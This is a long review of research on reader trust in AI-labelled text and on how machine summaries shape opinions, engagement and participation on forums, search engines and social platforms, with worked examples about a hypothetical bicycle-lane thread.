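Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three kinds of abstract, but the increase for fully machine-written ones was only 0.03. Trust in these was significantly above zero in only one of the two groups, but that doesn't make the difference between the groups significant. The machine's abstracts did change rank, from the highest average trust when the source was hidden to the lowest when it was shown. The groups had only about 35 people each, so even this change could be partly chance.

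The researchers kept asking the group without labels to guess whether a machine was involved, so that group wasn't a neutral comparison either. Many of them looked for clues about who or what wrote the abstract, while those who knew the source paid more attention to whether it reported any results. Disclosure may have helped by ending the search for clues. If so, it should help most on sites where readers are already suspicious.

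When readers later saw all three versions side by side, 55% of those who knew the source chose the one the model had rewritten. Those who didn't know had no clear favourite. So the label made human content rewritten by the model more attractive, at least to people who use these tools themselves.

### Blind comparisons of summaries of many people

The experiment in *Evaluating AI-Generated Summaries* comes closest to testing summaries of a discussion. Three experts and an AI program each summarised feedback from 113 employees. Then 200 people rated the four summaries on language, adequacy and overall quality, and on how likely each was to be written by AI. They couldn't reliably identify the AI summary, so the comparison was effectively blind. They clearly preferred the AI summary, which in some respects beat some of the experts' summaries.

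Raters inclined to trust AI still gave higher marks to the text they suspected was a machine's, and sceptics gave it lower marks, although neither group could reliably identify the machine's text. Suspicion can therefore affect ratings as a label would, even when a person wrote the summary. The result is encouraging for machine summaries, but it is based on only one. Raters who hadn't read all 113 responses also couldn't have noticed what a summary left out.

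In *Faculty perceptions of AI-versus-human-summarized narrative exit survey data*, Reynolds, Kauschinger and colleagues dealt with that problem, but their raters knew which summaries were machine-written. Five staff members at a nursing school read comments from 134 departing students, along with summaries by a human analyst and by Microsoft Copilot. On average, they gave Copilot's summaries 5.9 out of 7 and the analyst's 5.0. The analyst took about 30 hours and Copilot about 90 seconds.

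Most of that advantage came from criteria other than accuracy, on which Copilot scored 5.5 and the analyst 5.3. The largest gap, 6.3 to 4.3, was in suggesting next steps, which only Copilot's instructions had requested. The five raters were also among the paper's authors, who had predicted that the AI summaries would do at least as well as the analyst's. One rater complained that Copilot had missed the students' frustration with a teaching method.

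Other blind tests support the view that readers don't dislike good machine text as such. Dolan (2025), in *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*, reports that people found GPT-4's unlabelled summaries of scientific papers clearer than the researchers' own, and more often took them for human writing. In a follow-up with 250 people, participants also understood the science better from GPT-4's summaries. The first test found that people trusted a summary's author more when the text was GPT-4's, but the follow-up did not. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also found no general penalty for unlabelled posts that AI had altered.

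Readers who aren't told that a machine wrote a text can still reject it for its faults, as the markers in the Australian trial did with Llama2-70B's summaries. Newer models, however, have fewer obvious faults.

### A penalty before there is anything to read

People can also object to machine summaries before seeing one. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany about organised public discussions. The survey covered 12 tasks in running one, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three assigned to a human and three to AI, and said how interested they would be in taking part in such a discussion.

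Interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) when AI did the task, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). These effects are small, but there was no text to judge, so both drops came entirely from the idea of AI doing the work.

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's model, the penalty grew by 0.13 points for each point higher that someone rated the risks of AI. A person one point above the average would lose about 0.43 points of interest, and a person one point below it about 0.17. People with a favourable view of AI showed little or no penalty. A town that advertises an AI-run consultation could therefore lose some sceptics before it begins, and improving the summary would not recover the opinions they never submitted.

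Respondents disliked having AI summarise content, organise arguments and combine opinions, the tasks specialists usually recommend for it, but they didn't mind it checking facts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising because they consider AI less suited to fact-checking. A possible explanation is that people want another person to listen to their opinions but don't mind who checks facts.

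People who take part in experiments with AI-assisted discussions sometimes prefer the AI's work to a human's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that participants in such experiments are paid or required to attend, whereas real consultations depend on volunteers. Their own respondents judged AI-assisted discussion from only a short description, and might have changed their minds after trying it. Both results could be true, because people may be reluctant to join but satisfied once they have taken part.

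### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers studied reactions like these before language models became common. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use a program's predictions even when it predicts better than they do. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) explains that people rely less on a program after seeing it make a mistake, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and doubt that it can learn. The paper also cites a 2020 review that lists five causes, including false expectations and a lack of control.

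Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. People in their studies were more likely to follow the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) calls both appreciation and aversion context-dependent and notes that aversion is often stronger among experts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) adds that subjective or emotional tasks increase aversion.

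Summarizing a discussion involves both kinds of task. Counting how many people favour the bicycle lane resembles the calculations that people gladly leave to a program, but deciding whether a comment is angry or joking does not. The theories also suggest that readers who learn that a machine summary left out the bus driver may give up on machine summaries altogether, but may excuse the same omission by a club secretary as a bad day. However, these older studies mostly concern advice and forecasts, where people eventually find out who was right, whereas readers of a thread summary don't later get a correct version to check it against.

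### Three explanations of the label effect

The label effect may come from prejudice, with readers marking a text down for its origin whatever its merits. Readers may also reasonably infer from a machine label that nobody took much trouble over the text or will answer for it. Or they may want contact with another person, in which case no improvement in quality could satisfy them. This last explanation is close to TsviBT's argument about testimony.

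An experiment could tell these apart by adding information to the label. Readers would see one of two machine-written texts, either a count of opinions on Mill Road or a retelling of the bus driver's story. For some of them the label would also state that a named moderator had checked the text against every comment and would correct any mistakes. Others would see the same text labelled as the moderator's own work, so that researchers could measure the penalty. The explanations make different predictions:

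| Explanation | Count, unchecked | Count, checked | Driver's story, unchecked | Driver's story, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Reasonable inference | Penalty | Little or none | Penalty | Little or none |
| Wish for human contact | Little or none | Little or none | Penalty | Penalty |

No single row fits all the existing evidence, but some of it favours inference. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines. The paper's explanation is that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said that they protected someone's privacy than when it said that they saved money. Simple prejudice against machines would not predict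 that difference.

But reassurance doesn't always work. The same review cites an experiment in which news readers saw detailed notes on AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they liked the detail, and they checked sources more often, but they trusted the articles less and subscribed less. The notes may have revealed more machine involvement than readers had imagined, or alerted them to risks they hadn't considered.

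The results for fiction suggest that readers want human contact. Perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than perceived effort did, and describing the AI as a person's tool didn't help. Yet the penalty was just as large when readers judged coherence and logic, which looks more like prejudice. The AI models in Haverals and Martin's experiment strengthen that suspicion, because they showed the same bias with no obvious need for human contact. They probably learned it from human writing.

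Readers have more reason to let an AI label affect their judgment of a summary than of a poem. A poem's style is all on the page, so someone who has read it closely has less need of the label. But readers can't see from a summary what it left out, so they still have good reason to ask who compared it with the comments. Distrusting a summary because of its label is unfair only if the reader assumes that a human would have checked more thoroughly, which may not be true.

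### How little comes from real communities

Nearly all this evidence comes from strangers who read a text once, for pay, with no stake in it. Members of a forum see summaries every week, know some of the people in them and remember past mistakes. None of these experiments independently varied the true author and the stated author of a summary for people whose own comments were in it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studies Amazon reviews by real customers, who see no label and form suspicions on their own. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues randomly varied the use of AI in live discussions among about 400 students in Finland in spring 2026 (*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*). These discussions were closer to a real consultation, though their topic was AI itself.

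Some evidence about behaviour comes from social media, where *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made posts seem less accurate but had few wider effects. If the same is true of summaries, readers who rate a labelled summary lower may still use it just as much.

A forum can't run the full crossed design honestly, because it would have to tell some members that a person had written a machine's text. It could instead have a moderator check every summary and tell a random half of readers about the check. The text would be identical and both labels would be true, so any difference in ratings would come from knowing that someone had checked. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 points four times out of five takes about 340 readers in each half. A large forum could reach that number in a day,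 but a town forum with ten commenters never could.

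## What summaries do to opinions and to the discussion itself

A summary may shape what people think even if they distrust it. It could also change the discussion it describes, because they may then write something different from what they would have written without it, or decide they have nothing to add.

### Percentages and prose above a lopsided thread

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of machine summary on 144 people who read simulated discussions of political topics. One described the commenters' arguments in prose, and the other gave the percentages who agreed and disagreed. People who saw the percentages moved further towards the majority's opinion than people who read only the comments. The prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their opinions less.

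Suppose that 100 people comment on the Mill Road bicycle lane, 80 in favour and 20 against. A resident who reads ten of the comments at random will find eight in favour on average, but about one time in nine she will find six or fewer, so she gets only a rough idea of the majority's size. A summary line reading "80% agree" gives her the exact figure. If she opposes the lane, she learns that she is in a small minority. She may take the majority as evidence that she is wrong, or she may not want to stand out.

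A prose summary might read, "Supporters say the lane would make cycling safer, while opponents worry about parking and traffic." This describes both sides correctly but gives each half a sentence, so the resident may conclude that opinion is evenly divided.

This could affect her own opinion. Suppose she starts undecided, at 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and then moves a fifth of the way towards the percentage of people she believes are in favour.

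| What she sees | Share she believes is in favour | Her opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the comments | 70% | 54 |
| "80% agree" | 80% | 56 |
| Half a sentence for each side | 50% | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but their order matches what Govers and colleagues found. A precise percentage may also sway her more than an impression from a few comments.

Neither format is clearly better. The prose summary keeps the resident from following the crowd, but only by misinforming her about the crowd's size. A forum that adds percentages to correct this false balance will also add pressure to conform. The percentage is correct, but it describes only the people who commented. If the town has 5,000 residents, the 4,900 who stayed silent could be split differently. Writing "80 of the 100 people who commented" might at least remind readers whose opinions the figure covers.

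Even summaries written carefully by people can misrepresent how opinion is divided. Peters and Ziegele used human-written summaries that deliberately listed three arguments on each side. These improved readers' knowledge and slightly improved their comments, but the same format above a thread split 80 to 20 could suggest that opinion was evenly divided.

According to an apparently machine-written review of the full paper in CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, GPT-4.5 wrote the six threads, some civil and some toxic, and the participants were Americans with a fixed time to read. On a real forum, people know some of the commenters and can stop reading whenever they like, so both effects could be larger or smaller there.

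### What people read first

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives, so a summary at the top of a page could have more influence than the same summary further down. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no summary. The others had a machine summary, at the top or in the middle, that emphasised either benefits or harms.

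The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the answers of people who saw a summary and those who saw none. Positive numbers mean that people who saw a summary answered more favourably.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 | −0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The summaries of benefits changed attitudes, but their effects on intentions and policy support were too small to distinguish from chance. The summaries of harms affected all three. But the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, and Xu and colleagues don't conclude that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

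Placement mattered less than having a summary at all. Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by another 0.17 standard deviations. Doing the same with a summary of benefits shifted them by 0.10, which wasn't significant on its own. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI.

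Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a stronger effect of order when people read both a summary and the texts behind it. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description. They then read either Amazon's machine summary or four customer reviews and rated the product again. Finally, they read the other and gave a last rating.

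The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". Their published equation predicts how far, on average, someone with an average earlier rating shifts towards the summary. The table gives these predicted shifts on a five-point scale of attitude to the product.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
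|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Part of the difference between the effects of negative and positive summaries may come from the scale. Someone who rates a product 4 out of 5 after reading the seller's description can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. The scale can't easily explain why a summary of either kind had about twice as much influence when people read it first.

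The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When they contradicted the summary, people moved towards the reviews, so reading the original texts could largely undo a misleading first impression. But everyone in this experiment was shown the reviews, and someone on a website who stops after the summary doesn't get that correction.

People also seemed to underestimate how much the summary affected them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. These measures aren't quite the same, since people can be swayed by something they didn't find useful. Still, when someone says "I listen to people over AI", as one participant wrote, that isn't good evidence that a summary had no effect on them.

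*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which machine summaries of history subtly shifted people's political opinions even when the facts were right. A summary has to choose which facts to include, and that choice can favour one side even if every sentence is true.

Discourse can show its summary above the thread, where members can see it before they form an opinion. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it would have the most influence there. A summary at the bottom would mostly reach people who had already read some comments, and it would save them less time.

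### The shoppers who said they would buy

The most widely reported effect on decisions is much larger. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, covered in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read product reviews or machine summaries of them. They said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading positive summaries, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

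The 31-point difference is probably not all due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If half the participants read each version and each person counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 21 points. The purchases were imaginary, and the researchers chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. A summary of such a review can drop the minor complaints and keep the verdict. Most reviews are less decisive, so summarizing them might have a smaller effect.

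Before running the purchase test, the same team measured how summaries alter reviews. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

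For the Amazon reviews, every model's most common change was from positive to neutral. That should make people less keen to buy, but the 70 shoppers reported being more keen. The conflict may exist because the purchase test used extreme reviews. If not, a short, fluent text may make a product attractive even with less praise.

A change of classification isn't always a mistake. One reviewer called a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful", listed its faults and ended by returning it. The classifier labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. But the summary included both the good points and the return, and a shopper could reasonably think it conveyed the reviewer's conclusion better than a neutral summary would have.

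Live Science also wrote that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked about the reviews. In the earlier version of the paper, the corresponding figure of 57.33% comes from a different task, in which models had to determine whether news events from after their training had happened, so it doesn't measure how often a summary invents something about a tablet. That version also tested only GPT-3.5 and three small models, all well behind those of late 2026.

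The results suggest that condensing a text can change a decision, and that counting changes of tone doesn't reliably predict the direction of that change. Each summary covered a single review, so the results don't show what happens when a machine combines hundreds of opinions.

### Better comments and less engagement

Summaries may also affect whether readers join a discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites where participants could interact. People who saw machine summaries wrote better comments, with no consistent rise in toxicity or negative feeling. But they engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summaries.

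The fall in engagement may explain some of the improvement. Suppose that ten people would normally comment, five writing comments worth 4 points and five writing comments worth 2, for an average of 3. If three of the weaker commenters read the summary and decide not to comment, the average rises to about 3.4, although nobody has written anything better. Summaries may also help people directly by showing them what others have already said, so that they can answer it instead of repeating it.

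Less engagement isn't always a loss. If someone opens the Mill Road thread just to find out when work starts, a summary that answers the question serves them well. The forum loses more when a bus passenger who knows about the stop on Harbour Street reads only the summary, but would have commented after reading what the driver wrote.

The drift towards the summary's wording is harder to interpret. If the summary mentions parking and cycling safety, a passenger might write about safety in general instead of the layout of the bus stop, and the thread would lose a specific piece of evidence. But a comment that disputes the summary would also be close to it in meaning, because both would be about the same subject. Similarity can therefore rise because people copy the summary, argue with it or stay on topic.

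### Summaries on live platforms

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries*, Pan, Wang and Li (2026) used a natural experiment to study machine summaries tied to particular moments in videos on Bilibili, a Chinese site where viewers post short comments that scroll across the video as it plays. They compared segments of the videos to separate the effect of a summary from that of an exciting scene, which would attract comments anyway. Here too, the summaries made comments more similar, but they also increased the number of comments.

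Pan and colleagues attribute the extra comments mainly to anchoring, since the summary gives viewers something to respond to. They attribute the similarity to both anchoring and people's habit of saving mental effort. But because these summaries describe a video, they can't substitute for the other viewers' comments. A thread summary has more potential to reduce engagement, since people can read it instead of the conversation.

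Earlier research on video summaries, which Liu and Zhang review, is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found that summaries increased engagement, especially with long or practical videos, while Wei and colleagues found that they reduced comments and upvotes. For shopping sites, Alavi and Nozari found that reviews covered a narrower range of topics after Amazon introduced its summaries, but Su and colleagues found that summaries made the content of reviews richer. The two findings about reviews are compatible, since each customer could write in more detail about battery life, for example, while fewer customers mention anything else.

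Liu and Zhang tested whether Weibo's summaries, which were much more cheerful than the posts they described, made later posts more cheerful too. In November 2024, Weibo had summaries for some trending hashtags and not others, so they compared how sentiment changed over time under 2,209 hashtags with a summary and 2,728 without one. Because they compared changes, it doesn't matter if one group's posts were more cheerful to begin with.

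Liu and Zhang found no significant effect. Under hashtags with positive summaries, sentiment changed by 0.04 points less than under hashtags without summaries, on the same scale of about −2 to 2, with a margin of error of about 0.08. For negative summaries, the difference was 0.01, with a margin of about 0.12. The results stayed the same when they matched hashtags by type, popularity and time on the trending list.

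This is good evidence against a large effect on Weibo as a whole, but weak evidence about people who read the summaries. At the time, users had to scroll down to a folded summary in the mobile app and tap it to see the full text on another page. If only one in ten people posting had done this, the summary could have raised each reader's sentiment by 0.4 points without moving the average outside the margin of error. Weibo has since made its summaries more prominent, so the effect could be different now.

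The test also measured sentiment, which isn't the same as opinion. A resident who changes her mind about the bicycle lane after reading a summary may write just as cheerfully or angrily as before.

### When AI helps people write and reply

Platforms also use language models to encourage participation in ways other than summaries. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested writing aids on 680 Americans in groups of five. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income, with ten minutes for each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or suggested ways to start a comment.

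All four tools made comments longer. People with the chatbot averaged 28.6 words per comment, compared with 18.8 in groups without AI. Suggested openings also spread participation more evenly within groups and made replies more likely. People with the chatbot or suggested replies became more likely to say that AI would help them join online discussions.

Readers in the same groups were less pleased, and all four tools increased the number of dislikes. People in the chatbot and suggested-openings groups rated others' comments as less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did, and many participants described machine-assisted writing as generic or robotic. The quality of later replies also appeared to fall once machine-assisted comments had entered a thread, even when the people replying weren't using the tool.

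Some participants may have given these lower ratings because they suspected AI use, as readers do when text is labelled as AI-written, and not because of the writing itself. In the groups with AI, participants thought that 38% to 44% of the others were using it, compared with 14% in the groups without it. They had the tool on their own screens, so they had good reason to suspect that others did too.

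Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chatbot groups shared wording with the chatbot's replies, so most people didn't simply copy it. A quarter of the requests to the chatbot were to check facts, and people often asked it for casual information about the topic. When people chose a ready-made reply, nearly half of their choices agreed with the previous speaker and about a fifth disagreed. A tool like this could make a discussion friendlier while hiding how much people disagree.

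Another way to increase participation is to add AI agents to the discussion. In the experiment described in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 63% of people who posted in all-human discussions received no reply. With AI agents, this fell to between 21% and 27%. People who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in the all-human discussions got one that quickly.

An agent can keep a commenter talking, but it can't replace the human readers they may have come for. If a machine promptly replies to the bus driver's account of the collisions, the thread looks livelier even if no neighbour has read the account. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of a healthy discussion, whether the platform adds summaries, writing aids or agents.

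### Why the results on participation differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Peters and Ziegele asked people how likely they were to comment and found a small increase among those who saw a summary. According to the CHI 2026 map, Govers and colleagues also asked about willingness to engage and found that summaries had no significant effect, although the tone of the thread did. Heseltine and colleagues observed engagement on an interactive site and found a decrease. Someone can honestly say that a summary makes her more willing to comment and then leave because she has learned enough.

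The experiments also differ in how freely people could leave. Peters and Ziegele set a minimum time on the page, and Møller and colleagues set aside paid time for each discussion. These designs can show how a summary or tool affects people who stay, but not how many would have left, which may be the larger effect on a real forum.

Studies on live platforms avoid that problem, but users may not read the summaries. Few people may have opened them on Weibo, so the study could have missed a real effect on those who did. In a laboratory, everyone sees the summary, usually once and on a subject the researchers chose. The laboratory results therefore come closer to showing what a prominent summary can do, while the Weibo result shows what happened when a platform made summaries easy to miss.

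The effect of a summary also depends on what it covers. A summary of comments can replace reading them, a summary of a video can give viewers something to talk about, and a search summary can lead people to a discussion they didn't know existed. A forum's owners would learn most from studies of summaries placed where theirs will be, above comments that members can skip.

### Whether summaries drain the discussions they depend on

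Evidence from the largest test goes against critics' fear that readers will stop at the summary, fewer people will contribute and eventually there will be little left to summarise. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) followed 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025, while Google was introducing AI Overviews, the machine summaries above its search results. Google lets these summaries cite ordinary communities but not adult ones, though both appear in normal search results. The study therefore compared how activity changed in the two groups after Google expanded the feature to six more countries in August 2024.

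| Communities | Daily comments before | Daily comments after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The gap between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the earlier average in ordinary communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4% on the same measure, so the increase came mainly from new commenters rather than from regulars writing more. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most relative to their size. The researchers found that the summaries had no clear effect on the number of new posts.

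About a quarter of the estimated effect comes from the decline in adult communities. The comparison assumes that, without the summaries, ordinary communities would have declined by the same number of comments as adult ones. Anything else that affected the two groups differently after August 2024 could distort the result. The groups had followed parallel trends before then, which supports the comparison, but they differ greatly in size and purpose.

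Zhang and colleagues explain the increase by distinguishing facts from experience. A summary can fully answer "What is the capital of France?" but not "What is it like to live in Paris?", so people with that kind of question follow the link to the discussion. Communities based on opinions, advice and personal experience gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 in those based on facts. Someone looking for the start date of the Mill Road works might stop at a search summary, but someone wondering what it is like to step off a bus into a bicycle lane would have reason to open the thread.

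Communities based on experience lost most of their advantage over factual ones after August 2025, when Google extended AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page, to most of Reddit's users. Their extra gain in comments turned slightly negative, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. People could now ask AI Mode for more about Paris instead of visiting the discussion. As search tools get better at answering such questions, a link in a summary may bring in fewer people.

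Sites that mostly contain facts have already lost visitors. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's page views by about 15%. They also cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so fewer views could eventually mean fewer editors.

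A summary inside a forum can't bring in visitors in the way that a search summary can, because the people who see it have already arrived. The number of comments depends on how many people visit and what share of them comment. If a search summary raises visits by a fraction v and a summary above the thread lowers the share who comment by a fraction c, the number of comments becomes

(1 + v)(1 − c)

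times what it was. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a thread and 2% comment, which gives 20 comments. If 12% more people visit but the forum's own summary makes visitors 20% less likely to comment, the thread gets about 18. It would need 25% more visitors to get back to 20. These rates are invented, and no study here measured both effects in the same place, but they show how a forum could lose comments from its own summaries while gaining some from Google's.

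The claim that summaries draw people away from discussions is therefore too broad. It holds better for factual sites than for discussions of personal experience, and better for conversational search than for short summaries with links. The experiments by Heseltine and colleagues give some reason for concern about summaries inside a forum, but nobody has shown that such summaries have made a live community shrink.

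There is more consistent evidence that summaries narrow what people write about. Comments drifted towards the summary in the simulated threads of Heseltine and colleagues, became more alike on Bilibili and covered fewer topics on Amazon. A forum could lose variety this way even if it kept all its members. If the first summary of the Mill Road thread leaves out the bus stops, the next passenger may write about parking instead, which would make the next summary even less likely to mention the stops.

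## When people accept a summary and when they return to the original

Some communities accept machine summaries. r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum about Anthropic's language model, has an official bot that summarises discussions and updates the summaries as comments come in. In March 2026, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, posted by usefulposter, drew attention to a new Hacker News rule. One user then suggested that the site copy the bot, which might reduce repeated arguments. Another had seen it on a couple of posts and been "pleasantly surprised by how useful it seemed", but a third answered, "Just read the posts instead of an AI slop summary".

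Someone can support the ban and still want the bot, since an official bot's summary isn't presented as anyone's opinion. But members of a forum about a language model are probably easier to please than most people, and three comments on another site are weak evidence of how they feel.

On the EA Forum, an account called SummaryBot comments on posts with an "executive summary" and a list of key points. Each comment ends with a note saying that the forum's team generated it automatically and inviting readers to reply if they find a mistake. The bot summarizes one author's post, not the discussion below it, so that author can correct the summary. Under a post about how chatbots differ from human conversation partners, one critic responded to the post's own section headings, which the summary had reworded, so the summary hadn't kept that critic from reading the original.

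The team has also made fun of the account. One April Fools' Day, the team presented SummaryBot as a new version with less human oversight that begged readers to free it. The summaries ended with a notice that all mistakes were the bot's own, instead of the usual note telling readers which people to contact.

### Buttons that few people press

Reactions vary more on forums that run on Discourse software. BoingBoing, a blog about culture and technology, tried an early version of the summary feature on its forum. According to *Q&A on Non-Moderation Matters (Mechanics, How-To, etc.)*, a support thread there, established members could create a summary of a long discussion for everyone else. The site hoped this would help people who didn't have time to read every comment, and that fewer people would comment without reading the topic at all.

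An icon marked the summaries as machine-made, but one member had to ask what it meant. Another pointed out that if someone later changed their username or made their account anonymous, a stored summary could still connect the old name to what they had written. The administrator agreed that the software should delete or regenerate summaries in such cases. Summaries of discussions about the blog's articles were poor because the articles were on a different site, so the model had only the title, a link and the replies.

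Some members enjoyed the novelty and tried the summary feature on threads full of jokes. Others were angry, and later comments in *Q&A on Non-Moderation Matters* describe summaries that credited a quotation to the person who had quoted it. One member thought the company was using the community to test unfinished software. These complaints are about early models. Better models are more accurate, but they don't supply the accountability wanted by a member who said they would "happily settle for mere accuracy and accountability."

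A smaller community, the users and developers of the programming language Chapel, switched the feature off. In *AI in Discourse*, Brad asked them whether they wanted to keep the summary button, which Discourse had enabled by default. One respondent didn't mind it as long as people could choose, and another tended to turn such features off in case they were wrong. A third could easily ignore the button but thought it was bad for the forum because it gave others an easy alternative to reading carefully.

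Brad removed it because most people preferred that or didn't object, the discussions were fairly easy to follow anyway, and he wanted to save energy and be cautious about sharing members' conversations. He added that anyone who needed a summary could still paste a thread into an AI tool of their choice. When he asked about the other features, one member spoke up for the button that translates and proofreads, so the community was not against every use of AI.

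On the forum for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, someone opened the thread *Do Fedora have to add AI summary to Fedora Discussion, too...?* to complain about AI summaries. One member agreed that seeing AI tools everywhere can be annoying, but thought a summary might help newcomers to a very long discussion. Another member, hankuoffroad, noticed that the summary button had disappeared from long posts and wanted it back for "walls of text".

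Indifference may be more common than either liking or dislike. In 2024, Discourse asked members of its own support forum whether they used its summaries, in a topic titled *Gebruikt u AI-samenvattingen?* (Dutch for "Do you use AI summaries?"). One member hadn't decided against them but never thought of using them. Another read quickly and preferred an existing button that shows all of one person's posts in a thread. A moderator used the summaries every few days and found them very useful at times but also liable to miss critical information. This moderator thought "there may be a diamond in the rough", and so read the whole topic for anything important.

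Discourse later let customers switch on summaries with one click, using a language model that it hosted. A staff member reported in Discourse's *New Experiment* that a large number of sites had done so. But one administrator replied that the feature was "practically in zero use" in their communities, and that they kept it mainly because it was cheap. Another hesitated to enable it because it would be hard to take away again. The number of sites with a summary button is therefore weak evidence of how many people read summaries. All these accounts come from people who chose to comment, and Discourse could provide much better evidence by publishing how often people press the button and how far they then scroll.

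### What readers of search summaries do

In a February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, 30% said they didn't, and the rest weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026).

Some people find AI summaries useful even though they hardly trust them. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Among those who had come across the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including only 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. Yet 72% found the summaries at least somewhat useful. Since 72% and 46% add up to 118%, at least 18% must have found the summaries useful while having little or no trust in them. These people may use a summary to decide what to look up, or they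 may rely on it even though they would criticise it if asked.

Few people check the sources. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes the main figures from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which counted clicks instead of asking people how often they clicked.

| What users clicked | Visits with an AI summary | Visits without one |
|---|---|---|
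| An ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| A link inside the summary | 1% | No summary to click in |

People clicked ordinary results about 47% less often when Google showed a summary. The summary may not have caused all of that difference, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, and people who want a simple fact are less likely to click anyway. But the drop was nearly as large in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, so summaries probably caused most of it. People clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, which is harder to explain away because those links are the most direct way to check the summary.

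People who ask chatbots about the news report checking much more often. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers 27 countries and regions. Across them, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Headlines about the 4% can mislead, because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Roughly four in ten of those users said they always or often click through.

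British users seem less diligent. Only 4% of British respondents used a chatbot for news, and 1% of all British respondents said they often clicked through from one. That would be about a quarter of users, though rounding makes this very approximate. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which one in four British ChatGPT users said they click on links. A publishers' association launched that study, and its members lose readers when people don't click.

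"Four in ten users" and "1% of visits" don't contradict each other, because the first counts people and the second counts occasions, many of which will be trivial, such as looking up a shop's opening hours. Chatbot users are also unusually keen on news. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), a co-author of the institute's report warns that people misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible.

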